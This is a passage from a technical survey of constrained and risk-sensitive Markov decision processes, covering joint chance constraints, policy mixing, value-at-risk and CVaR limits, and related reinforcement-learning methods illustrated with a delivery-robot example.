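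They list reinforcement learning with linear constraints among the cases where the single-run and expected versions agree. That is correct if the constraint limits an average over runs. If each run's own frequencies must satisfy the constraint, it becomes an almost-sure budget, and the two versions differ, as *switch* and *stick* show. One can also write this budget as a utility by setting $F(D)=-\infty$ for every run that exceeds it, which is the infinite penalty that Sauté uses.

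## Bounds on the probability of ever failing

Sometimes no policy can guarantee safety on every run. If a gust of wind can always push a drone into a wall, the designer has to settle for safety with high probability. For a set $G$ of safe states and runs of $N$ steps, a joint chance constraint is

$$\Pr(S_t\in G\ \text{for all}\ t=0,\dots,N)\ge\alpha.$$

"Joint" means that the limit applies to the whole run and not to each time step separately.

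The probability of ever failing is linear in the ordinary occupancy measure when unsafe states are absorbing. But a robot can often leave an unsafe state, for example by driving out of a forbidden zone. How it should act afterwards depends on whether the run has already failed, which the current state doesn't record.

Suppose a shift of the delivery robot fails if either delivery is fast, at least half of all shifts must succeed, and each slow delivery takes one extra unit of time. The *stick* policy meets the requirement and loses one unit per shift on average. A robot that can't remember its first speed, and drives slowly with probability $y_1$ on the first delivery and $y_2$ on the second, needs $y_1y_2\ge\tfrac12$, so it loses at least $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ units on average. After a fast first delivery, the shift has already failed and a slow second delivery only wastes time, but a robot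 without memory may still drive slowly.

### One bit of memory

Schmid and colleagues add a single bit to the state, a flag $b$ that starts at 1 if the first state is safe, drops to 0 when the run enters an unsafe state, and then stays at 0. The final flag $b_N$ is 1 on successful runs and 0 on all others, so the probability of success is $\mathbb{E}[b_N]$, which is linear in the augmented occupancy measure.

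To find the best policy, they replace the constraint with a reward $\lambda$ for success. If $K$ is the total task cost of a run, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[K-\lambda b_N]+\lambda\alpha.$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, dynamic programming solves the inner problem. With task costs $k(s,a)$ for each step and $k_N(s)$ for the final state, it works backwards from the end of the run:

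$$J_N(s,b)=k_N(s)-\lambda b,\qquad J_t(s,b)=\min_a\Big\{k(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[J_{t+1}(S_{t+1},b_{t+1})\mid s,b,a\big]\Big\}.$$

Without the flag, the reward at the end would depend on the entire run and this recursion would not work. When $b=0$, the reward is already lost, so the recursion only minimises the task cost. This part doesn't depend on $\lambda$, and the algorithm computes it only once.

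For the delivery robot, a fast delivery sets the flag to 0.

1. Before the second delivery, if $b=0$, the robot should drive fast, at no further cost.
2. If $b=1$, driving slowly gives $1-\lambda$ and driving fast gives 0, so the robot should drive slowly when $\lambda>1$.
3. Before the first delivery, again with $\lambda>1$, driving slowly leads to a total of $2-\lambda$ and driving fast to 0.

The best policy is therefore "always fast" for $\lambda<2$ and "always slow" for $\lambda>2$.

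### Mixing two policies

Always driving fast succeeds with probability 0 and always driving slowly with probability 1, but the designer asked for one half. At $\lambda=2$, the two policies and any mixture of them are equally good. Under the *stick* policy, the robot tosses a fair coin before the shift to choose between always driving fast and always driving slowly, which meets the requirement exactly.

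In general, as with a single expected-cost constraint, a mixture of at most two deterministic policies is optimal. Schmid and colleagues show this for continuous states by treating each policy's expected cost and success probability as a point in the plane. Mixtures fill the convex hull of the deterministic points. The point with the lowest expected cost among those with a success probability of at least $\alpha$ is on the edge of the hull, and every point on the edge is either a deterministic point or on a line segment between two of them. They state that two policies suffice for every achievable point. In a finite problem, a point inside the hull can require three, but the algorithm needs only points on the edge. Convexity again gives strong duality.

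To find the right $\lambda$, Schmid and colleagues use bisection. A higher $\lambda$ never lowers the success probability of the best policy, and never lowers its cost either. The search starts between $\lambda=0$ and

$$\lambda_{\max}=\frac{\text{cost of the safest policy}-\text{lowest possible cost}}{\text{highest possible success probability}-\alpha},$$

which is $(2-0)/(1-0.5)=4$ for the deliveries. Each round solves the dynamic program at the midpoint and keeps the half of the interval that contains the right value. At the end, the algorithm mixes the policies $\pi_{\text{low}}$ and $\pi_{\text{high}}$ from the two ends of the interval. If their success probabilities are $V_{\text{low}}$ and $V_{\text{high}}$, it chooses $\pi_{\text{high}}$ with probability

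$$p=\frac{\alpha-V_{\text{low}}}{V_{\text{high}}-V_{\text{low}}}.$$

After $M$ rounds, the mixture's cost exceeds the optimum by at most $\lambda_{\max}/(4\cdot2^M)$. For the deliveries, 20 rounds reduce this bound to about one millionth of a unit. But with continuous states, the dynamic program needs an approximation such as a grid, and the bound doesn't include the resulting error.

*Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) solves finite problems exactly with two linear programs in sequence, so bisection isn't needed. The first program finds the best $\lambda$. The optimal mixture combines the lowest-cost and the safest of the policies that are optimal for this $\lambda$. The method also covers tasks in which a robot must reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. For these tasks, the flag takes the values "failed",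 "under way" and "reached".

### One coin toss per run or one per step

A robot can also randomise at every step. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study policies that do this by tossing a biased coin to choose between two actions. Both the actions and the bias depend on the current state. They prove that, under continuity conditions, some policy of this kind is optimal among all stationary policies.

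This result is for a different constraint, which requires that from every safe state, the next $T$ steps are all safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The constraint applies again whenever a run returns to a safe state, so one failure doesn't permit further failures for the rest of the run. But the probability of failing during a run longer than $T$ steps can exceed $\varepsilon$. With $T=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a run of 100 steps can fail with probability $1-0.9^{10}\approx0.65$.

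Finding the optimal coin for every state is intractable in practice, so Shen and colleagues train several policies with different safety limits and use a linear program to choose two to mix and their weights. Mixing helps where the best achievable reward is a strictly convex function of the permitted risk. In one test, a point had to reach a goal beyond several dangerous regions. At a failure probability of 17%, the deterministic policy took a detour and had a mean reward of 0.87, while the flipping-based policy sometimes went through the gap between the regions and had a mean reward of 1.83. Above about 22%, the advantage disappeared because the deterministic policy could use the gap too.

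The safety calculated by the linear program doesn't carry over to the published algorithm that executes its solution. The program averages the rewards and success probabilities of two policies over complete runs, which is correct if the robot draws one policy per run, but the algorithm draws again at every step. If the two policies are "always fast" and "always slow" with equal weights, drawing once per shift gives *stick*, which fails in half the shifts, while drawing once per delivery gives *independent*, which fails in three quarters of them.

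Shen and colleagues also tested their method on Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, where they limited expected cost instead of failure probability. Mixing raised the mean reward at the same expected cost, but again only where the reward curve was convex.

### Failing on purpose

In their 2023 experiments, Schmid and colleagues compared the flag with an older method, based on Boole's inequality, that penalises every unsafe step. In the first test, a vehicle with noisy motion had to approach a target and avoid an unsafe area with probability 0.9. Both methods achieved this, with an average cost of 7,260 for the flag and 7,580 for the older method. The difference came from runs that had already failed. The older policy left the unsafe area as quickly as possible, while the policy with the flag drove straight through it, because unsafe steps after the first added no penalty.

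The gap was larger when the cheapest states were themselves unsafe. With a required success probability of 0.6, the costs were 4,122 and 5,822.

In another test, the policy had to catch as many fish as possible in 100 time steps while keeping the stock above a minimum with probability 0.75. The policy with the flag caught 130.13 units, compared with 121.69 for the policy from a version of the algorithm that penalised every unsafe step. Once the stock had fallen below the minimum, the policy with the flag fished for whatever was left. The other policy protected the stock until near the end and then let it collapse.

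Schmid and colleagues call such policies "controversial". The algorithm finds the correct optimum, but the optimal policy can fail deliberately when failing gives a better objective value than succeeding. In the delivery example, nothing forces the robot to fail, but it fails in half the shifts because the constraint allows it. A designer who sets $\alpha=0.99$ to allow for unavoidable accidents may get a robot that uses the remaining 1% to save time. Schmid and colleagues conclude that the formulation suits tasks that start afresh after each run, repeat very many times, and have a constraint that no longer matters once a run has broken it.

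### Counting only the successful runs

In a June 2026 follow-up, *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues change the objective and minimise cost over safe trajectories only. They argue that the cost of a failed run is often irrelevant, since an airline, for example, gains nothing from the fuel it saves when a plane crashes.

Simply setting the cost of every failed run to zero would make the problem worse. A robot that faced an expensive journey could crash to erase the cost. Instead, the optimiser chooses a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 for each run, together with the policy:

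$$\min_{\pi,w}\ \mathbb{E}[w K]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[w\,b_N]\ge\alpha.$$

A run with weight 0 adds nothing to the cost and doesn't count towards the required successes. The optimiser can give a high-cost successful run weight 0, so making the robot crash has no advantage. Since weights never exceed 1, the true probability of success is still at least $\alpha$.

For a given $\lambda$, it is best to count a run only if it succeeds and costs less than $\lambda$. The flag alone doesn't determine this, so the state also has to include the cost so far. Adding an artificial final step where the controller chooses whether to count the run turns the problem into an ordinary constrained MDP. Tracking the cost makes the calculation larger. In the experiments, a grid of 50 by 50 positions needed 225 cost levels for each position, and solving the problem for one value of $\lambda$ took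 80 to 110 seconds.

The paper illustrates the change with a one-step example. One action costs nothing and always fails, and the other costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The required success probability is 0.25. Under the standard objective, the only optimal policy picks each action with probability one half, so it chooses certain failure in half the runs and succeeds in a quarter. Under the new objective, always taking the second action is also optimal. It succeeds in half the runs, and a weight of one half on each success gives a counted cost of 0.25.

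However, the coin toss is still optimal, because counting all of its successes also gives 0.25. Schmid and colleagues propose a second optimisation to select the safest of the optimal policies. As written, it maximises the *weighted* success probability, which is 0.25 for both policies, so it can't separate them. Maximising the unweighted probability, with the counted cost and the original constraint held fixed, would select the policy that always tries. They found no measurable ambiguity of this kind in their larger experiments.

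The main experiments used a simulated delivery robot that had to reach a target past obstacles within 15 steps, with a success probability of at least 0.6 and as little driving effort as possible. Under the standard objective, the robot gave up near the start on some runs and took a long, safe route on the others. In the paper's opening example, counting only safe runs reduced the average cost of successful runs from 21.8 to 19.7. Four further layouts show where the savings of the standard policy come from:

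| Average cost | Successful runs: standard | Successful runs: new | Failed runs: standard | Failed runs: new | All runs: standard | All runs: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 0.96 | 6.85 | 9.84 | 12.53 |
| Simple with a slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 0.68 | 6.75 | 9.46 | 11.39 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 8.47 | 10.16 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 0.73 | 4.10 | 5.85 | 5.93 |

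The standard policy has a lower cost over all runs because its failed runs cost almost nothing, while the new policy's failed runs have a high cost because the robot tries to reach the target. In the layout with a slit, allowing more failures under the standard objective only increased the number of runs in which the robot stayed near the start, and did not lower the cost of successful runs. Under the new objective, the robot used the extra risk to take the shortcut through the slit.

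Schmid and colleagues also trained neural networks on the new objective with reinforcement learning. The resulting policies behaved similarly to those from dynamic programming, but their successful runs had higher costs in every layout except the simplest. In the layout with a slit, the learned policy never used the shortcut.

### Runs without an end

If a run never ends, there is no final flag to read. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, published in August, solve this by recording the moment of the first failure:

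$$\psi_{t+1}=b_t-b_{t+1}.$$

This indicator is 1 on the step when the flag drops and 0 on all others. (If the first state is already unsafe, $\psi_0=1$.) Its sum over a run is 1 if the run ever fails and 0 otherwise, so a limit $\varepsilon$ on the probability of ever failing becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\psi_t\Big]\le\varepsilon.$$

The constraint is now an expected sum over steps, even if runs can leave the unsafe states and enter them again.

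The task cost in this problem is discounted, but the constraint is not. With $\gamma=0.9$, cutting the cost by 1 at the first step lowers the discounted total by 1, but the same cut ten steps later lowers it by only 0.35. The penalty for a first failure stays the same. A risk that is worth taking early may therefore not be worth taking later, even in the same state. Cordiano and colleagues add a variable $\phi$ that starts at 1 and follows $\phi_{t+1}=\gamma\phi_t$, and they multiply the cost of each step by $\phi_t$. A policy that takes $\phi$ as an input no longer needs the time step as well.

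A bound on the probability of ever failing can be impossible to satisfy. If every action has at least a 1% chance of causing a failure at every step, the run eventually fails with probability one. To satisfy the bound, the probability of a first failure at step $t$ has to shrink fast enough that the sum over all steps stays below $\varepsilon$. For instance, probabilities of $0.05\cdot0.5^t$ sum to 0.1. This is possible even with unbounded random disturbances. In an example from Cordiano and colleagues, a controller can steer the system towards a safe target so that the expected squared distance to the target shrinks by a constant factor per step. The probability of failure at each step then shrinks at least as fast, and the sum is small enough if the run starts close to the target.

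The paper also claims that its algorithm, which raises $\lambda$ while the risk is too high and lowers it otherwise, converges to a single deterministic policy that is optimal and meets the limit. The proof requires the failure probabilities of successive policies to converge, but this can fail. In the delivery problem, the best policy switches between always fast and always slow as $\lambda$ moves around its critical value, so the failure probability jumps between 1 and 0, and if the limit is one half, only a mixture of policies is optimal.

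In practice, the method uses neural networks to approximate the values. Cordiano and colleagues tested it on a vehicle that was allowed to hit an obstacle in at most 10% of runs. From one starting point, the learned policy hit the obstacle in 4.5% of 200 runs, each about 30 steps long, at an average cost of 528.3. A controller that replanned at every step, using 25 random scenarios, hit it in 17% of runs at an average cost of 672.0. This controller took an average of 2.94 seconds per decision, compared with 0.01 for the learned policy. Across 185 starting points, the learned policy stayed within the limit at 168. At the other 17, its failure rate was as high as 71%. After hitting the obstacle, the vehicle continued along the lowest-cost path, so this formulation still permits deliberate failure.

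### Limits on the probability of overspending

A designer can also limit the probability that a run's total cost $C$ exceeds a budget $d$, requiring $\Pr(C>d)\le\varepsilon$. This is a value-at-risk (VaR) constraint, because VaR is the cost level that a run exceeds with at most a chosen probability. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the almost-sure budget.

One bit of memory is no longer enough, because a flag that records only whether the robot has exceeded its budget doesn't show how much of the budget is left. If the budget allows four fast deliveries out of ten, a fifth fast delivery breaks it but a second doesn't, and the flag is the same before both. The robot therefore has to track its running cost, as it does for an almost-sure budget, and the number of possible totals can make an exact solution take a lot of computation. An optimal mixture again needs at most two deterministic policies.

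For a learning algorithm, this exact constraint has a practical drawback: only runs that overspend produce a signal. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, replace it with a stricter condition that uses the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the total cost. For a threshold $\rho$ above the mean, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality gives

$$\Pr(C\ge\rho)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(\rho-\mu)^2},$$

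and their algorithm, VaR-CPO, keeps the right side below $\varepsilon$. To learn the variance from single steps, it adds the discounted cost so far, $y_t$, and the current discount $\gamma^t$ to the state. The squared total is then a sum over steps:

$$C^2=\sum_t\gamma^t\big(\gamma^t c_t^2+2y_tc_t\big).$$

For the delivery policies and a threshold of 2, the bound is exact for *switch* and *stick*, at 0 and 1/2. For *independent*, it gives 1/3 when the true probability is 1/4, so a limit of 0.3 would wrongly exclude this policy. The bound is conservative because it has to hold for every distribution. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, the mean must be 4.4 standard deviations below the threshold, whereas 1.6 would be enough for a normal distribution.

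Tangri and Calliess prove a limit on how far a single policy update can violate the Chebyshev condition, but not that the probability of exceeding the cost threshold stays below $\varepsilon$ during training. The condition makes sense only while the expected cost is below the threshold. When it isn't, the algorithm temporarily switches to a limit on expected cost.

One of the two tests of VaR-CPO is a walk across a frozen lake. A snow tile always costs 2. An ice tile costs 0.5, plus another 10 if the agent slips, which happens with probability 0.1, so its average cost is lower but it is riskier. The constraint allowed at most 5% of runs to reach a total cost of 15. Two slips are enough to reach 15, and a path with six ice tiles has a probability of 0.11 of doing so. Algorithms that ignored cost or limited only its average chose the ice. An algorithm with a CVaR constraint met the limit on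 average but still had violations, and only VaR-CPO switched completely to the snow.

In the other test, a simulated four-legged robot had to run fast without emptying its battery in more than 10% of runs. With a large battery, the untrained robot was already safe. It never emptied the battery while training with VaR-CPO, but sometimes did with the other methods. With a battery one tenth the size, training started with an unsafe policy. VaR-CPO couldn't avoid early failures, but it was the only method that trained the robot to limit its battery use and still run well.

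## Variance, CVaR and other measures of tail risk

A limit on the probability of overspending does not account for how much a run overspends. *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) illustrates this with a choice between a gamble that costs 0 or 2 with equal probability and a sure cost of 0.5. The gamble costs nothing in half of all runs, so its value-at-risk at a tail probability of one half is 0, and would still be 0 if the high cost were 2,000. By this measure, the gamble looks better than the sure cost of 0.5.

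A designer who cares about the size of bad outcomes can limit the variance or the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of the total cost $C$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(C)\le v\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C)\le d.$$

$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C)$ is the mean of $C$ over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs. At $\varepsilon=1/2$ it is 2 for the gamble and 0.5 for the sure cost. At $\varepsilon=1$ it equals the expected cost, and as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0 it approaches the highest possible cost. Constraints on CVaR therefore range from the expected-cost constraint to the almost-sure budget.

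Adding the running total to the state makes variance and CVaR functions of the occupancy measure, but not linear ones. The exact methods make the problem linear again by fixing one more number, a guess of the mean for variance or a cost threshold for CVaR. They then search for the best value of that number.

### Limits on variance

In the two-stage problem of Mannor and Tsitsiklis, a decision maker can earn anything at zero variance only by remembering whether the first gamble paid 0 or 1. The second reward can then offset the first, so the total is always 1. Without memory, the second reward is uncorrelated with the first, so their variances add and the total's variance is at least the first gamble's 1/4.

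This means turning down a further reward of 1 after winning the gamble. Always taking it would give a total of 1 or 2, which is at least as good on every run, but the variance of 1/4 breaks the limit. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that a decision maker who receives unexpectedly large early rewards may seek losses later to keep the variance small. CVaR doesn't have this defect, because lowering the cost of some runs never raises the mean cost over the worst fraction of runs.

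Randomising can also help. In another of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0, a risky action gives a reward with mean 1 and variance 1, and the variance limit is 1/2. A deterministic policy has to take the safe action. Taking the risky action with probability $p$ gives a mean of $p$ and a variance of $2p-p^2$, so $p$ can be as high as 0.29.

To find good policies, one can write the variance as a minimum:

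$$\operatorname{Var}(C)=\min_m \mathbb{E}\big[(C-m)^2\big].$$

The best $m$ is the mean. For any fixed $m$, the expectation is linear in the augmented occupancy measure. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, use this to maximise the mean of the total reward minus $\lambda$ times its variance. They guess $m$, solve the augmented MDP, set $m$ to the mean of the resulting policy, and repeat. They prove that this method reaches a local optimum after finitely many rounds, and a global one under a condition that a standard portfolio problem meets. In their experiments, the method found the global optimum for portfolios and queues, but only local optima for an inventory problem. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that problems with variance constraints are NP-hard in general, so no fast method is likely to find the global optimum every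 time.

### CVaR as a minimum over thresholds

A similar formula exists for CVaR. Bäuerle and Ott take it from Rockafellar and Uryasev:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C)=\min_b\Big\{b+\frac1\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-b)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $(C-b)^+$ is the amount by which $C$ exceeds the threshold $b$, or zero if it doesn't. Raising $b$ by a small amount $h$ increases the first term by $h$ and decreases the second by about $h\Pr(C>b)/\varepsilon$. This lowers the sum as long as $C$ exceeds $b$ in more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs. The sum is smallest when $b$ is the value-at-risk, where it equals $b$ plus the average excess over $b$ among the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs. For the delivery policy *independent* and $\varepsilon=1/2$, the best threshold is 1. $C$ exceeds it by 1 in a quarter of shifts, so the CVaR is $1+2\cdot\tfrac14=1.5$.

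To minimise CVaR, we need the best policy and the best threshold, and we can search for them in either order:

$$\min_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C)=\min_b\Big\{b+\frac1\varepsilon\min_\pi\mathbb{E}\big[(C-b)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

Bäuerle and Ott solve the inner problem as an ordinary MDP.

1. Fix $b$ and add a memory variable $z$ that starts at $b$ and follows $z_{t+1}=(z_t-c_t)/\gamma$. Sauté later used the same update for the remaining budget.
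2. Charge nothing during the run, and at the end charge the amount by which the run exceeded the threshold. With $n$ steps left, the lowest expected charge $W_n$ satisfies
$$W_0(s,z)=\max(-z,0),\qquad W_{n+1}(s,z)=\min_a\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[W_n(S',(z-c(s,a))/\gamma)\big].$$
3. Repeat this for other thresholds and keep the one with the smallest $b+W(s_0,b)/\varepsilon$.

They prove that, for a fixed threshold, remembering more than $z$ doesn't help. If runs never end and costs are discounted, stopping the calculation after $n$ steps changes $W$ by at most $\gamma^n c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $c_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost of a single step.

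The recursion also implies that costs don't matter while $z$ is so large that the robot can't exceed the threshold. Once $z$ is negative, every further unit of cost counts in full, so the optimal robot minimises its expected remaining cost. It therefore can't ignore safety after exceeding the threshold, whereas a robot under a joint chance constraint can ignore safety for the rest of the run once it has failed.

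The approach works for other criteria. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) keeps the remaining threshold as memory but optimises the probability of missing the target instead of the expected shortfall. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) covers the optimised certainty equivalents, a family of measures that for costs have the form $\min_b\{b+\mathbb{E}[\ell(C-b)]\}$ with a convex loss $\ell$. CVaR is the case $\ell(x)=x^+/\varepsilon$.

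Bäuerle and Ott tested their method on a casino game. A gambler starts with 5 units and plays five games, each with an 80% chance of winning, and may bet any whole number of the units in hand. They simulated each optimal policy 100,000 times. The table gives the mean final capital over the worst runs:

| Policy optimised for | Worst 88% | Worst 51% | Worst 15% | Worst 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
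| Worst 88% | 36.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Worst 51% | 17.65 | 12.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Worst 15% | 7.66 | 7.41 | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| Worst 2.5% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The policy optimized for the worst 88% of runs bets everything every time and ends with either 160 or nothing. The policy optimized for the worst 2.5% never bets. Even the cautious policy optimized for the worst 15% loses everything in its worst 2.5% of runs, so the choice of $\varepsilon$ matters a great deal.

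Searching over $b$ is difficult because the function to minimise is not always convex, so a local search can end at the wrong threshold. But the function changes by at most $(1+\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ per unit of $b$, so a fine enough grid finds the minimum to any accuracy. Each grid point requires solving a separate MDP, and the possible thresholds in the casino game range from 0 to 400.

### A CVaR limit is not convex

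Suppose the delivery robot must keep the CVaR of its cost at or below 1, with $\varepsilon=1/2$. The *switch* policy always has cost 1, so it meets this requirement. Another policy makes both deliveries fast in a quarter of shifts and both slowly in the rest. Its cost is 2 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, so its mean cost over the worst half of shifts is also 1.

If the robot tosses a fair coin before each shift to choose between these two policies, the cost is 2 with probability 1/8, 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 3/8. The worst half of shifts consists of the 1/8 that cost 2 and a further 3/8 that cost 1, so the CVaR is $(0.25+0.375)/0.5=1.25$. The mixture therefore violates a limit that both policies satisfy. Its occupancy measure is the average of the two policies' occupancy measures whatever the state includes, so adding memory to the state cannot make the constraint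 convex.

The threshold formula explains why. A policy satisfies $\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C)\le d$ exactly when at least one threshold $b$ satisfies $b+\mathbb{E}[(C-b)^+]/\varepsilon\le d$. Without discounting and for $b\ge0$, we can split the excess into contributions from single steps, with $y$ as the cost so far:

$$b+\frac1\varepsilon\sum_{s,y,a}\tilde q(s,y,a)\Big[(y+c(s,a)-b)^+-(y-b)^+\Big]\le d.$$

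For a given threshold $b$, this inequality is linear in the augmented occupancy measure $\tilde q$, so the set of measures that satisfy it is convex. The permitted set is the union of these sets over all $b$, and a union of convex sets need not be convex. In the example, *switch* satisfies the inequality only at $b=1$, and the other policy satisfies it only at $b=0$.

The designer can solve one linear program per threshold $b$ and keep the best solution. Suppose the robot should make as many fast deliveries as possible under a CVaR limit of 1.2. The best average is 0.6 fast deliveries per shift at $b=0$, 0.7 at $b=0.5$, 1.1 at $b=1$ and 1 at $b=1.2$. The best solution, at $b=1$, chooses *switch* in 90% of shifts and *always fast* in the other 10%. Randomising never helps a robot that only minimises CVaR, but it can help one that maximises something else under a CVaR limit.

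A coarse grid is riskier here than in pure minimisation. With a limit of exactly 1, the threshold $b=1$ permits one fast delivery per shift, but every lower threshold permits at most half a fast delivery on average. Even a fine grid would therefore miss half the achievable value if it omitted $b=1$.

### The risk level as memory

A running total can take many values, so in 2015 Chow, Tamar and colleagues proposed tracking the current tail fraction instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. They also expected a single solution to give the best policy for every initial tail fraction. Many later papers adopted the method, but it does not always find the optimum.

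*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with rewards, so CVaR here is the mean over the *lowest* half of outcomes, and higher is better. A run starts in state A or B with equal probability. State B gives a reward of 10. In state A, the agent chooses between a safe action, which gives 0, and a gamble, which gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4.

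Evaluating a fixed policy works. If the robot gambles, the lowest half of runs consists of all the losses, which are 20% of runs, and another 30% of runs from B. Their mean is $(0.2\cdot(-50)+0.3\cdot10)/0.5=-14$. We can also calculate this state by state. Of the runs in the tail, a share $\zeta_A=0.4$ comes from A and $\zeta_B=0.6$ from B. Since each state accounts for half of all runs, the tail contains 40% of the runs through A and 60% of those through B. In general, with $p_s$ as the probability of state $s$ and $R$ as the reward,

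$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(R)=\min_{\zeta}\sum_s\zeta_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\varepsilon\zeta_s/p_s}(R\mid s),$$

where the shares $\zeta_s$ sum to 1 and satisfy $0\le\varepsilon\zeta_s\le p_s$. The minimum picks out the true tail, because no other selection of half the runs has a lower mean. Applying the formula at every step updates the tail fraction along the run.

To optimise the policy, Chow and colleagues chose the best action inside the minimum, separately for each possible tail fraction. The robot can then respond to how the tail is divided between A and B. But this division describes which runs turn out worst, rather than an event during a run, and it depends on the robot's own actions.

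In the counterexample the safe action is best, with a CVaR of 0, but the method reports a value of 4. The method picks the safe action in A when A's share of the tail is below 0.6 and the gamble when it is above 0.6. At 0.6 both actions have a value of 0 in A, and B contributes $0.4\cdot10=4$. No other division of the tail gives a lower value, so a finer grid of risk levels doesn't remove the error. The method also rates the two actions equally at this division, although the gamble's true CVaR is $-14$.

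The problem is circular because each action is best only at the tail fraction that the other produces. If the robot plays safe, the worst half of runs is exactly the half that passes through A, so the correct tail fraction in A is 1. The gamble is then better, because its mean is 40. If the robot gambles, the correct tail fraction in A is 0.4. The safe action is then better, because every outcome in the gamble's tail is a loss of 50.

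Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, turn this into a general test for deterministic policies. A policy passes if there are tail fractions along each run that pick out the worst runs, add up correctly at every transition and lead the policy to the actions it actually takes. The decomposition evaluates a policy correctly if and only if the policy passes. Policies that ignore the risk level always pass. For policies that fail, the decomposition overestimates the CVaR of the reward, so they look safer than they are.

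Godbout and Durand also show that a single policy cannot work for all tail fractions, whatever the algorithm. In a version of the counterexample with three actions in A, initial tail fractions of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a level of 0.5 in A, but each requires a different action there. A policy that depends only on the state and the level must act the same way in all three cases. They therefore recommend training a separate policy for each tail fraction, as the threshold method already does.

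Hau and colleagues confirm that their result does not affect threshold methods, but it does affect work built on the 2015 method, including an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. Remembering the risk level does work for value-at-risk, because the formula for value-at-risk takes a maximum over divisions of the tail, and swapping that maximum with the maximum over policies does not change the result.

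### Risk measures that need no added memory

The entropic risk measure, $\frac1\beta\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta C}]$, is the main example. If $y$ is the cost so far and $F$ the future cost, then $e^{\beta(y+F)}=e^{\beta y}e^{\beta F}$. The factor $e^{\beta y}$ is the same for every option, so the cost so far doesn't affect which option is best. With discounting, the policy may still need the time step, because later costs are smaller, which makes the robot less averse to risk over time.

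For small $\beta$, the entropic risk is approximately $\mathbb{E}[C]+\frac\beta2\operatorname{Var}(C)$, as Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz explain. At $\beta=1$ it is 1 for *switch*, 1.24 for *independent* and 1.43 for *stick*, compared with 1, 1.25 and 1.5 from the approximation. Unlike CVaR, the entropic risk depends on every run, and it gives exponentially more weight to runs with larger $C$. A designer who wants to limit the average of the worst 5% of runs can't determine that average from it.

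Memory also becomes useful again when entropic risk is a constraint alongside another objective. In the delivery example where an urgent or fragile order determines the first speed, suppose the robot should drive fast as often as possible while keeping its entropic risk at most 1 at $\beta=1$. Without memory, it can drive fast on the second delivery with probability at most 0.27, for an average of 0.77 fast deliveries. A robot that remembers its first speed can always choose the other speed for the second delivery, which gives exactly one fast delivery and a risk of 1.

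Nested risk measures avoid added memory by applying a risk measure at every step instead of once to the total:

$$v_t(s)=\min_a\big\{c(s,a)+\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon\big(v_{t+1}(S')\big)\big\}.$$

*Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* derives equations of this kind for finite runs and for discounted infinite runs. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that, under standard conditions, some stationary policy is optimal in the infinite case.

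Nested CVaR can be far from the CVaR of the total cost. Suppose a shift has ten deliveries, each of which independently costs 1 with probability one half and 0 otherwise. The mean total over the worst half of shifts is 6.2. Nested CVaR at the same tail fraction is 10 because it uses the bad outcome at every step, but a total of 10 occurs in only about one shift in a thousand. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the CVaR of single-step cost in the long run, much like the per-step constraint of Lee and colleagues.

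### Learning under risk constraints

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*, measured how much memory is worth in a small problem with ten steps. Without a constraint, the agent earns 25 at a cost of 25. They then set a cost limit of 15 and searched for the best policy by brute force:

| Limit applies to | Best return without memory | Best return with memory |
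|---|---|---|
| Mean over all runs | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| Mean over the worst half | 12.07 | 14.40 |
| Mean over the worst tenth | 9.40 | 13.93 |

The values in the first row are equal, as they should be for an expected-cost constraint. The benefit of memory grows as the tail fraction shrinks.

Their algorithm, RAC, tracks how the cost so far compares with the costs at which the policy usually reaches the current state. A neural network estimates this comparison as a number between 0 and 1. The guarantee is approximate. If each update changes the action probabilities only slightly and the policy varies smoothly with this number, the constrained quantity exceeds the limit by an amount that vanishes as the updates get smaller. Yang and colleagues do not prove that RAC finds the best policy.

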